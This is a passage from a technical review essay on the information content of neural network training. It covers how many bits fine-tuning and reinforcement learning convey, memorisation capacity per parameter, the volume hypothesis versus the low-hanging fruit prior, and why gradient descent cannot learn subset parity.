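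*Bits That Count*, which appears to be that companion paper, reports that a few bits in a single example can often be enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits.

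The rising curve is weaker evidence of teaching than it may seem. In the model that predicts it, the concepts are unrelated and the learner masters each in one step, so the curve rises only because there are many concepts. A rise in EDL per example therefore does not show that later learning builds on earlier learning, which sequential learning requires.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds a certain number of bits per trained parameter, about 0.01 to 0.1 for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. If running out of capacity were the only reason adapters fell behind, the two thresholds should be similar, so the difference is puzzling. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

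*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines the distinction without counting bits. It separates training that makes the model more reliable at behaviours it could already produce from training that extends what it can produce. This definition can disagree with one based on bits, because a long list of unrelated corrections may take many bits even if the model could already produce every corrected answer.

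On either definition, how much information training absorbs from a dataset depends on the model as well as the data. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out data. The same dataset needed files of quite different sizes on different base models, and the dataset that needed the largest file on one model did not always need the largest on another.

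### Small in size, low in rank, few in bits

The argument's first premise is that one update changes a network only a little. This could mean that the parameters move a short distance, that the change has low rank, or that the change carries few bits about the data, and none of these implies the others.

How far an update moves the parameters depends on the learning rate and the length of the gradient. This distance matters for the second premise, sequential learning, because the gradient reliably predicts how the loss will change only near the current parameters. But a small move can carry a lot of information. If a program shifted each of a million parameters up or down by 0.0001 according to a coin flip, they would barely move, yet they would record a million coin flips. Doubling every parameter is a large move, but it takes only a few words to describe.

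The distance between parameters is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. David and colleagues compared two ways of compressing an adapter to about one bit per parameter. The method that stayed slightly closer to the original parameters kept only 3% of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the other kept 86%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on maths questions paired with the worked reasoning for different questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Crudely compressing the adapter then raised accuracy to 82.9%. Much of the recovery came from shrinking the parameter change, which had gone too far in a partly useful direction.

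Rank describes the pattern of a change to a weight matrix, the table of parameters that connects one layer of a network to the next. The matrix W turns the layer's input a into an output z = Wa. The parameter in row i and column j multiplies the input aⱼ and adds the result to the output zᵢ. If δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ, then the gradient for that parameter is

δᵢ × aⱼ

Every row of a single example's gradient is therefore the same list of inputs multiplied by a different number, so the gradient matrix has rank one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers determine all one million entries.

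One example that passes through a layer once gives a gradient of rank at most one for that layer's weight matrix. A batch of 100 images can give a gradient of rank 100, and a text of 500 tokens can give rank 500, because a language model applies the same matrix to every token. Common optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient according to its own history, generally raise the rank further. Even if every update had rank one, a thousand of them could add up to a change of rank 1,000.

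Fine-tuning nevertheless often works when the total change to a weight matrix has low rank. LoRA freezes the matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, whose rank cannot exceed a chosen number r. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters of rank 32 to imitate models that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The adapters were less than 0.5% of the models' size and were trained on only 100 problems, yet the adapted models matched the accuracy of the improved ones in all four cases. This is evidence about the sum of many fine-tuning updates, so it doesn't show that single updates have low rank or that training from scratch would work under the same restriction.

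Low rank does not limit the number of bits in an update much either. In the first layer of a simple image classifier, the input a is the image, so every non-zero row of a single example's gradient is a scaled copy of it. This update can be tiny and have rank one, yet still contain nearly the whole image. Averaging over a batch mixes the copies, and rounding loses some detail. But guaranteeing that an update carries few bits requires hiding most of what the gradient contains.

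### Adding up the information in noisy updates

Noise can do this. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that a training procedure generalises well on average if the trained parameters reveal little about the training data. They measured this by mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For error rates, with I bits of mutual information and n independent examples,

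average generalisation gap ≤ √(I ln 2 / 2n)

This bound closely resembles the Occam bound, with mutual information in place of description length. It holds on average over possible training sets, whereas the Occam bound holds for nearly every training set.

Pensia, Jog and Loh showed in 2018 how to limit I for training that adds random noise to every update. The final parameters cannot reveal more about the data than the updates reveal in total, as long as the program chooses its batches without looking at the parameters. For each update, the calculation is the same as for a message sent over a noisy line. If the network has d parameters, the update has length at most s before the noise, and each parameter receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

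bits per update ≤ (d/2) × log₂(1 + s² / dσ²)

For a network with a million parameters and noise about as long as the update, so that s² = dσ², the logarithm is 1 and the bound allows half a million bits per update. After 1,000 updates on 50,000 examples, the limit on the generalisation gap is about 5,900 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. Lowering the bound to 1 bit per update would require noise about 850 times as long as the update. The gap would then be at most about 8 percentage points, but noise that strong would usually ruin the training.

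The bound is so loose partly because it assumes the longest possible update at every step and treats every direction as equally informative. It also counts information again each time an update repeats it, and still counts information that later updates overwrite. Most training adds no noise, and the bound grows without limit as the noise level σ approaches zero. Choosing batches at random makes it somewhat harder to recover information about the examples from the weights, but it does not supply the independent noise that the proof requires.

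Requential coding gives much smaller totals because it counts only how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at each step. Measurements show that the student's updates contain few bits, but this does not follow from the size of the steps.

### How many bits a parameter can store

One can also measure how much a network has stored after training, rather than bound what each update might carry. John Morris and colleagues did this in *How much can language models memorize?* (2025) by training language models on sequences of random tokens. One random sequence doesn't help predict another, so if the model can encode a training sequence in fewer bits than the sequence's entropy, it must have stored the difference. As the number of sequences grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

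Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters. Their sequences had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits each. On a small language model with 2.2 million parameters they obtained these figures:

| Part of the model trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 updates | Bits per parameter after 256,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
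| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter of rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter of rank 5, MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter of rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Adapter of rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while MLP layers process each position separately. Adapters of nearly equal size stored about 50% more information in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, so the number of parameters alone does not determine capacity. The measured amounts were still rising slowly when training ended, and Tan and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

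These experiments also give a rough rate per update. The rank-16 adapter held about 570,000 bits after 16,000 updates, an average of 36 bits per update. Each batch contained 512 sequences (about 360,000 bits), and almost all of them were repeats. Over 256,000 updates the average was under 3 bits, because the adapter was nearly full for much of the run. These are averages of what remained at the end, and a single early update may have stored much more.

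Pretraining did not increase how much random data the adapters could store. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapters to a network with random parameters, and most stored slightly more than on the pretrained model once training could also adjust the overall scale of the network's outputs. Elicitation depends entirely on what the base model already contains, so storage capacity and ease of elicitation are different properties of a model.

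The estimate is lower for structured facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial datasets of facts in the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C." and estimated that the models store 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits.

Counting storage space can easily overestimate these rates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens. It calculates about 3 bits of capacity per token, which implies about 30 bits per parameter. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity would be 0.36 bits per token. The requential code for the language models in the previous section came to only about 0.05 bits per token.

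### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

What a model learns can be limited more by how much information training supplies than by how much the model can store. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a correct answer, and the model can learn from every token of it. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, called an episode, by writing its own answer, which a program then scores. A score of only "right" or "wrong" conveys at most 1 bit about the correct answer, however long the episode was.

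In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab argued that adapters have enough capacity for typical fine-tuning datasets. Another writer's summary of the essay, also titled *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), gives the calculation for reinforcement learning. At about one bit per attempt, ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits, whereas the smallest ordinary adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In the lab's experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on such tasks.

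In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, each attempt gives a model at most one bit of information on average, and only when the model is right half the time. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits. The online essay *bits per sample* describes a model that gives "blue" a 0.001% probability of following "The sky is". Supervised training supplies the word at once, which provides 16.6 bits. With reinforcement learning, the model would need about 100,000 guesses on average before being rewarded for the right one.

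In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little storage reinforcement learning needs. They built adapters from fixed matrices, so training adjusted only a few numbers. Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters of 16 bits each (208 bits in total) raised the GSM8K score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

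The run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, giving 90,000 episodes and up to 90,000 bits of reward. The adapter could have retained at most 208 of those bits. For a 208-bit description and 7,500 problems, the Occam bound limits the generalisation gap to about 10 percentage points, provided the problems were not already in the base model's training data. Morris and colleagues mention that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

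The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a table of results on harder benchmarks, the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained parameters at 91.8%. The baseline came from another group's evaluation, so some of the 15-point gain may reflect test conditions or answer format. The experiment is probably a case of elicitation, in which a very small change was enough because the base model could already solve most of the problems.

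Tan and colleagues compared what supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning store when they reach the same accuracy. They trained identical adapters with each method on 2,000 three-digit additions, which the base model solved 77% of the time, until both reached about 94%. They then measured how much more the adapters shortened the code for the training answers than for unseen answers, and subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, or only about 0.1 bits per example, and reinforcement learning had stored about 57 bits.

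The researchers also planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code that the model could not work out from the question. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, it stored none. It attempted each of the most frequent secrets 1,536 times and got the code right at most ten times, so there was almost never a correct answer to reward. In the addition task, however, most attempts were correct, and each rewarded attempt reinforced a complete answer. A limit of 1 bit per episode therefore restricts what a model can learn about answers it rarely produces, but the model can still memorise answers it produces often.

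The limit also depends on how the program scores the attempts. The blog essay *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a reward for every token would supply information in proportion to the length of the answer, and that a single success carries many bits when successes are rare, just as the improbable "yes" removed 3 bits of uncertainty about the eight rules. The rate is therefore low because the program scores whole answers as right or wrong, and a different reward could raise it without changing the size or rank of the updates.

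## Whether training finds the shortest description or the easiest path

Counting bits measures how much a network has learned, but doesn't explain why training settles on one of the many functions that fit the data. One explanation is that simple functions take up far more of parameter space than complicated ones, so almost any method that fits the data will find a simple one. A competing explanation is that training follows whichever steps lower the loss next, even if they lead away from a simpler solution. The premise that networks learn regularities in sequence is part of this second explanation.

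### Solomonoff induction and the volume argument

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simple explanations into a precise method of prediction. It starts with every possible computer program and gives a program of k bits the weight 2^(−k). It discards the programs whose output contradicts the data, then averages the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data are 0101010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints these ten digits followed by only ones might take 30. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so if only these two remained, the method would predict 0 as the next digit with near certainty.

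No computer can carry this out in full, and even approximate versions are exponentially slow, as the online essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out. A network that behaved like Solomonoff's predictor would need to get the same weighting without going through the programs one by one.

The volume argument describes how that could happen. Imagine filling a 100-bit tape with coin flips and running whatever program the tape begins with. The 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ possible tapes begin with it, while only 2⁷⁰ begin with the 30-bit program. A random tape is again 1,024 times as likely to hold the shorter program, even though no rule favors short programs. Lucius Bushnaq compares a network's parameters to the bits on such a tape. If a network had 30 on-or-off parameters, about a million settings of them would produce a function that needed 10 to be right, and 1,024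 would produce a function that needed 20.

Real parameters vary continuously, so the volume of a function is the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. As in the PAC-Bayes bounds, a larger volume means a shorter code, because the sender can transmit any of the settings that fit. Drawing random networks until one fits, known as guess and check, would be a complete training method, but it takes too long to be practical.

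The volume hypothesis holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more total volume than those that do not. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that each separate region of good settings can therefore be small, as long as there are many of them. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that the hypothesis is either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation, because whether a function generalises also depends on the data outside the training set. They prefer to start from simplicity, arguing that random networks tend to compute simple functions and that simple functions predict well if the source of the data is simple.

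### Whether random networks compute simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis made this claim in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using functions that give a yes or no for every combination of seven binary inputs. There are 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded each resulting function as a string of 128 answers. They measured each function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make its string.

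The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function chosen uniformly at random from all the functions would almost certainly be complex.

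Mingard and colleagues then weakened this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a distribution eight times as wide. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple target functions, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Wider starting distributions also led to worse generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

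A wider starting distribution also changes where gradient descent begins, which could affect the path as well as the volumes. But Mingard and colleagues used the random draws to calculate how complex the functions found by training should be. The calculation matched the main trends for several targets and training set sizes, which would be surprising if volume had little effect on the outcome.

Simplicity here depends on the architecture. "Copy the input to the output" is a very short program, but a fully connected network must learn to copy each digit separately. If it trains only on odd numbers in binary, which all end in 1, it can fit the data without learning to copy the last digit. So a function with a short program does not always occupy a large volume of parameter space. Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff induction is superficial or profound, and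 they do not rule out that gradient descent adds useful biases of its own.

### Whether training samples by volume

Even if simple functions occupy most of the parameter volume, training might not find functions in proportion to their volume. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared each function's volume with how often training found it. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on small batches, to train the same architecture a million times from different random starts. The networks learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The researchers stopped each run when the network had fitted every training image, then counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared.

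Guess and check would take too long to find random networks that fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the frequencies it would give using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide. About 10³⁰ labellings were possible, but the same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both the Gaussian process and gradient descent. The two probabilities for each of these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for gradient descent. Tests on clothing images, film reviews and radar data gave broadly similar agreement, as did several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for functions that generalise is mostly present before training starts.

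The comparison with 10³⁰ labellings makes the agreement look more remarkable than it is. In the same experiments, errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave a good estimate of how often several were misclassified together. Two methods will then agree about the labellings if they agree about how often each of the 100 images is misclassified. That is still real agreement, but any two competent classifiers will have trouble with some of the same digits. Infinitely wide networks of this kind also do not learn new internal features, and one would look for learning in stages in how such features are learned.

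Experiments that draw finite networks at random give less support. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), used two classes and at most 32 training examples, because drawing networks at random until one fits is impractical with larger training sets. Greater width improved the networks trained by gradient descent but hardly changed the randomly drawn ones. Gradient descent found networks that separated the classes by a larger margin, which is a clear bias of the training method. Greater depth made both kinds of network worse, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture.

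On the other side, researchers who used methods from molecular dynamics on much larger training sets estimated that, in many models, most of the volume had test results as good as those of well-tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. To examine training sets of intermediate size, they estimated how many parameter settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their program took a random walk through the settings and increasingly avoided combinations it had already visited often, so it eventually reached the rare ones. They worked out how common each combination was from the correction needed to even out the visits.

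They did this for three networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary parameters (+1 or −1), trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. That would reconcile the earlier results, although 600 images is still a small set and few practical networks have binary parameters.

Theory shows that the answer also depends on the network's shape. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, used a product of several matrices to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has low rank, so it contains much less information than its size suggests. They proved that as the matrices become wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data, whereas earlier proofs show that gradient descent can succeed.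 As the number of matrices grows, guess and check improves until it is perfect.

The reason is easiest to see without activation functions. In a wide product of two random matrices, each entry is a sum of very many independent terms, so the entries become almost independent and measuring some reveals almost nothing about the rest. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, tends to be close to rank one, so random draws already favour the right kind of table. In the experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth. A large volume of simple solutions is therefore enough for generalisation in some architectures, but at least in this model gradient descent can generalise without it.

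### The low-hanging fruit prior

Vaintrob and Panickssery proposed the rival account in 2023, in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. They call a part of a network that computes something useful a circuit. They argue that training finds circuits one after another, starting with the easiest improvement in reach, and keeps refining the circuits already found because starting again would take longer.

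The earlier comparison of 10 and 20 parameters shows how this differs from the volume argument. If each parameter is set by a coin flip, finding two separate 10-parameter circuits takes about 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries, while finding one indivisible 20-parameter circuit takes about 1,048,576.

The two solutions have equal volume because both need 20 parameters to be right. An indivisible solution with only 15 parameters would have 32 times the volume of the pair of circuits, so guess and check would usually find it first. A search that keeps partial successes would usually find the pair first, even though it is the longer solution, because finding the pair would take about 2,048 tries and finding the 15-parameter one would take about 32,768.

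This toy count leaves out most of what makes training work. If moving each of the 20 parameters the right way lowered the loss slightly, the gradient could guide them all at once, and the exponential count would not apply. The sum 1,024 + 1,024 holds only if the first circuit survives while the network finds the second. If each attempt at the second destroyed the first, the tries would multiply instead of adding. A large network also has many places where a circuit could form. With 1,000 independent places, there would be about one complete 10-parameter circuit before training began, but still almost no chance of a 20-parameter one.

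Vaintrob and Panickssery acknowledge that how hard a circuit is to learn depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as on the number of parameters. They also don't claim that step-by-step learning limits networks to shallow tricks, because later circuits can use the output of earlier ones. *Deep learning as program synthesis* gives an example from Olah and colleagues' 2020 work on an image classifier, in which a unit that responds to dog heads receives its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Eyes and fur help the network recognise many animals, so learning to detect them reduces the loss even before the dog-head unit exists. Reusing the eye and fur units also shortens the network's description, so in cases like this the easiest path may lead to a compact solution.

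### Two cues in one image

If training picks up whatever helps, it should learn several solutions to the same problem when they are about equally easy. Vaintrob and Panickssery tested this with images that combined a handwritten digit with one of a set of patterns, which they tuned to be about as hard to learn as the digits. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned both at comparable rates and combined them in its output.

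A calculation in the essay suggests that a network seeking the shortest description would still learn the second cue, because it reduces the loss. Suppose each cue alone identifies the class of 90% of images with certainty and leaves a random guess among ten classes for the other 10%. With one cue, the average loss is 10% of 3.32 bits, or 0.33 bits per image. If the cues fail independently, both fail on only 1% of images, and using both reduces the loss to 0.033 bits per image.

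The second cue therefore saves about 0.3 bits per image, or 18,000 bits over a training set of 60,000, the size of MNIST. A method that minimised description length would also learn the second cue if that cue took fewer than 18,000 bits to describe. So the result agrees with the low-hanging fruit prior but doesn't count against compression. Two cues that failed on exactly the same images would make a better test, because the second would save nothing once the network had fully learned the first.

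Vaintrob and Panickssery also examined the loss around the finished network, looking for directions in parameter space that would destroy its use of one cue and preserve its use of the other. They expected the overall loss to stay constant along these directions, since the network could solve the task with the remaining cue alone. Instead the overall loss rose, though only to about a tenth of the loss for the cue the network could no longer use.

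Very close to the solution, the loss surface was a simple bowl in which the two cues had no distinct directions. Further out it had what the paper calls sloped canyons, one for each cue. The loss rises on either side of a canyon, and the floor slopes down towards the point where the network uses both cues. If the floor were flat, a network that had learned to read digits would have no gradient towards using the patterns, and training would stop there. Because the floor slopes, training can continue, so learning one cue and then the other is a possible route. But a map of the loss around a finished network cannot show which route training took.

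Researchers observed training directly in a second model, which learned modular addition, or addition on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Such a network places the numbers around several circles and adds them as angles. Each circle is a separate circuit that gives partial information about the answer, and together the circuits identify it.

The circuits appeared in sequence, but often in pairs or triples that formed at or near the same time. Vaintrob and Panickssery say that this complicates their picture. If training found circuits independently, one by one, the waiting times between them would be random and close pairs would be unlikely. They did no statistical analysis of the timing, but they suspect that the explanation lies in the finer shape of the loss surface. Learning one circuit may make another easier to learn, or both may grow from the start and become visible together.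 Only the first possibility would be sequential learning in the sense of one regularity building on another.

### The demand for a learning story

Hänni's first objection to Bushnaq's proposal was that simple ideas can be hard to reach by small steps. The wheel is a simple idea, yet evolution, which works by small changes, has hardly ever produced one. Hänni thinks that gradient descent, which works the same way, could not invent most mathematical concepts, even though they are short to state and useful for prediction.

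Bushnaq answered that local steps can take a learner far from where it started, because what it already knows affects which problem it tackles next. Someone who wants to build a car, for example, might first work out a design for an imaginary setting where wheels turn without an engine, then use it as the starting point for the real problem, instead of trying random designs. On this view, even sophisticated rules for thinking could come from many rounds of ordinary fitting.

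As noted earlier, Vaintrob objected that a solution must also be reachable by a path of learnable steps, which he called a "learning story". He argued that a trained network holds the most economical change to its previous solution, which was itself a change to an earlier one. He gave parity (whether a set of binary inputs contains an odd number of ones) as a proven case in which the solution with the largest volume cannot be reached by such steps. He added that a network that had already learned some language and logic might still solve parity, but by a more roundabout algorithm than the one with the largest volume.

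Since Bushnaq accepted this, the remaining dispute was over how useful his simplified picture is. Vaintrob still thought volume worth studying, though less important than learnability. Hänni doubted whether randomly drawn networks generalise well at all. He argued that the success of networks trained by gradient descent is little evidence that they do, because guess and check is a different learning method. The results of Peleg and Hein and of Alexander and colleagues show that his doubt was reasonable.

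In a later comment, Bushnaq made a stronger case for small steps than he had in the debate. He argued that if 1,000 pieces of machinery must all be in place before any of them helps, the number of updates a local method needs grows exponentially with the number of pieces, which is no better than random search. If the network can learn the same solution in chunks that each lower the loss, the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest chunk.

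In his example, a network reaches a solution with 120 effective parameters by learning two parts of 50 each and then a 30-parameter part that joins them. The steps add up to more than 120 because the parts learned along the way need not be literal pieces of the final solution. If each parameter were set by a coin flip, learning in steps would take about 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ + 2³⁰ tries, or 2 × 10¹⁵, nearly all of them spent on the two large parts. Finding all the parameters at once would take about 2¹²⁰ tries, or 10³⁶.

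Bushnaq also suggested replacing volume in the theory with the width of the passages that lead to a solution from the rest of parameter space. In his view, the time it takes to reach a solution depends mostly on this width and less on the solution's volume. This is a conjecture that he had neither worked out mathematically nor tested. But it explains how he could agree with Vaintrob and still keep the volume argument as a first approximation, since a large region will often have wide passages leading to it.

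### Predicting the choice from the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer the most quantitative evidence that networks choose as a compressor would. They start from the two-part code, in which the cost of using a feature of the data is

bits to describe the model + number of examples × average bits per label

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the training set. A simple but inaccurate feature therefore gives the shortest description when there are few examples, and a complicated, accurate one does when there are many.

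The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digits were coloured so that colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. A network that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label, while one that reads the shape perfectly needs none. If the shape-reading network took 811 more bits to describe, it would become the better choice at 1,000 examples. With fewer examples, a compressor would rely on colour, even though its predictions would fail if the colours changed.

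A different arrangement reversed the effect. In this version, 15% of the images had the wrong label, so reading the digits perfectly could give at most 85% accuracy. Each image also had a strip of pixels, a watermark, that showed which of two colour schemes applied. The watermark and colour together determined the label exactly, but to use them the network had to memorise 100 arbitrary watermark patterns. The theory predicts that the network will read digits at intermediate training set sizes and switch to the watermarks once there are enough examples for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity of memorising the patterns. More data would then make the network less reliable on images with unfamiliar watermarks.

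Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length by scrambling all the others and measuring the prequential code length in excess of the final loss. They then trained ordinary small networks on training sets of many sizes. They tested which feature a network relied on by shuffling one feature at a time among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. Across variations in label noise, colour and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switching point, whereas the theory considers only models that use one or the other.

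This success does not settle whether networks prefer short descriptions or easy paths, because the experiment measures a feature's description length by how many examples a network of the same kind needs to learn it. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model, in their sense, is one that a network learns quickly. A function with a very short program but no learnable parts would have a very long description by this measure. The prediction is still genuine, because it combines separate measurements of each feature to forecast what happens when the features compete. But a supporter of the low-hanging fruit prior would expect much the same result.

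Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each training set size and stopped when it no longer improved. The switch from colour to shape is therefore a difference between finished networks trained on different amounts of data, not a change during training. A network trained on 10,000 images might learn colour in its first few hundred updates and shape later, or both together. The theory doesn't predict which, because its formula includes the number of examples but not the number of updates.

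The two orders are hard to tell apart if a network sees each example only once, because the number of examples then rises with every update. They are easier to tell apart when training reuses the same examples. A thousand further passes over 100 images leave the two-part description length of every feature unchanged, but they may give a slow circuit time to form. Pakman and colleagues' finding that gradient descent loses its advantage as data grow also concerns training set size. Of the experiments described here, only the modular-addition experiment shows circuits appearing in order within a single run, and they often appeared two or three at a time.

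## Functions that cannot be learned in small steps

In most of the experiments so far, the functions that networks learned easily were also simple, so the results fit both the volume argument and the low-hanging fruit prior. Telling the two apart requires a function that has a short description but is hard to learn in small steps. The standard example is subset parity, and the results about it are proofs.

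### Subset parity

In a simple example, each input has three bits, and its label depends on a secret subset of the positions, here the first and third. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so 100 has the label 1 and 101 has the label 0. The learner knows that the labels follow a rule of this kind but not which positions are in the subset.

The rule is very short. One bit per position says whether it belongs to the subset, so with 100 positions the description takes 100 bits plus a small fixed program. The rule is also easy to find by algebra. Write s₁ = 1 if the first position is in the subset and s₁ = 0 if not, and likewise for the others. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

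- 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. With 100 positions, slightly more than 100 random examples usually determine the subset, and the calculation takes around a million elementary operations.

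A learner that starts with a guess and tries to improve it gets no such help. The table compares the true subset with two partly correct guesses.

| Input | Positions 1 and 3 (true) | Position 1 only | All three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

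Each guess matches the true labels on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than chance. The same happens with any number of bits. Two different parities disagree exactly when the positions that belong to only one of their two subsets contain an odd number of ones, which happens on half of all inputs. A guess with 49 of 50 positions right is therefore no more accurate than one with none right.

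### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

A proof about gradient descent needs a bound on how much any gradient can depend on the hidden subset. The table alone is not enough, because training a network does not involve guessing subsets.

Writing bits and labels as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1 makes a parity the product of the bits in its subset. Two different parities agree on half of the inputs, so their product averages to zero and they are uncorrelated.

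Suppose a network with output f(x) trains on the squared error ½(f(x) − y)². For one parameter, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient is

average of f(x)g(x) − average of y g(x)

Only the second term contains the labels. Whatever training learns about the subset must come from this correlation between g and the hidden parity. (Cross-entropy splits in a similar way.)

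There are 2ⁿ parities of n bits, and because they are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular directions. The squares of g's correlations with all of them therefore add up to the average of g², as in Pythagoras's theorem, however complicated the network is. If that average is 1, the typical squared correlation is 2⁻ⁿ. With three bits this is 1/8, which is easy to detect. With 100 bits it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the correlation itself is typically 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A network could be designed to make g correlate well with some parities, but at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ can have a correlation above 1/1,000.

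A gradient estimated from 10,000 random examples fluctuates by about 0.01, which is ten trillion times the signal. Averaging over more examples would soon stop helping, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits.

The last step of the proof compares two training runs that start from the same parameters and add a little independent noise to every update. One run uses the gradient for the hidden parity, and the other leaves out the label term. With a million parameters and noise of 0.001 on each entry of the gradient, the two runs are almost indistinguishable after one update. The next update starts from parameters that still contain almost no information about the subset, so the same bound applies. After a million updates, the probability of any outcome still differs between the two runs by less than one in a thousand, on average over subsets. The run without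 labels predicts a randomly chosen parity no better than chance, so the run with labels does hardly better than chance.

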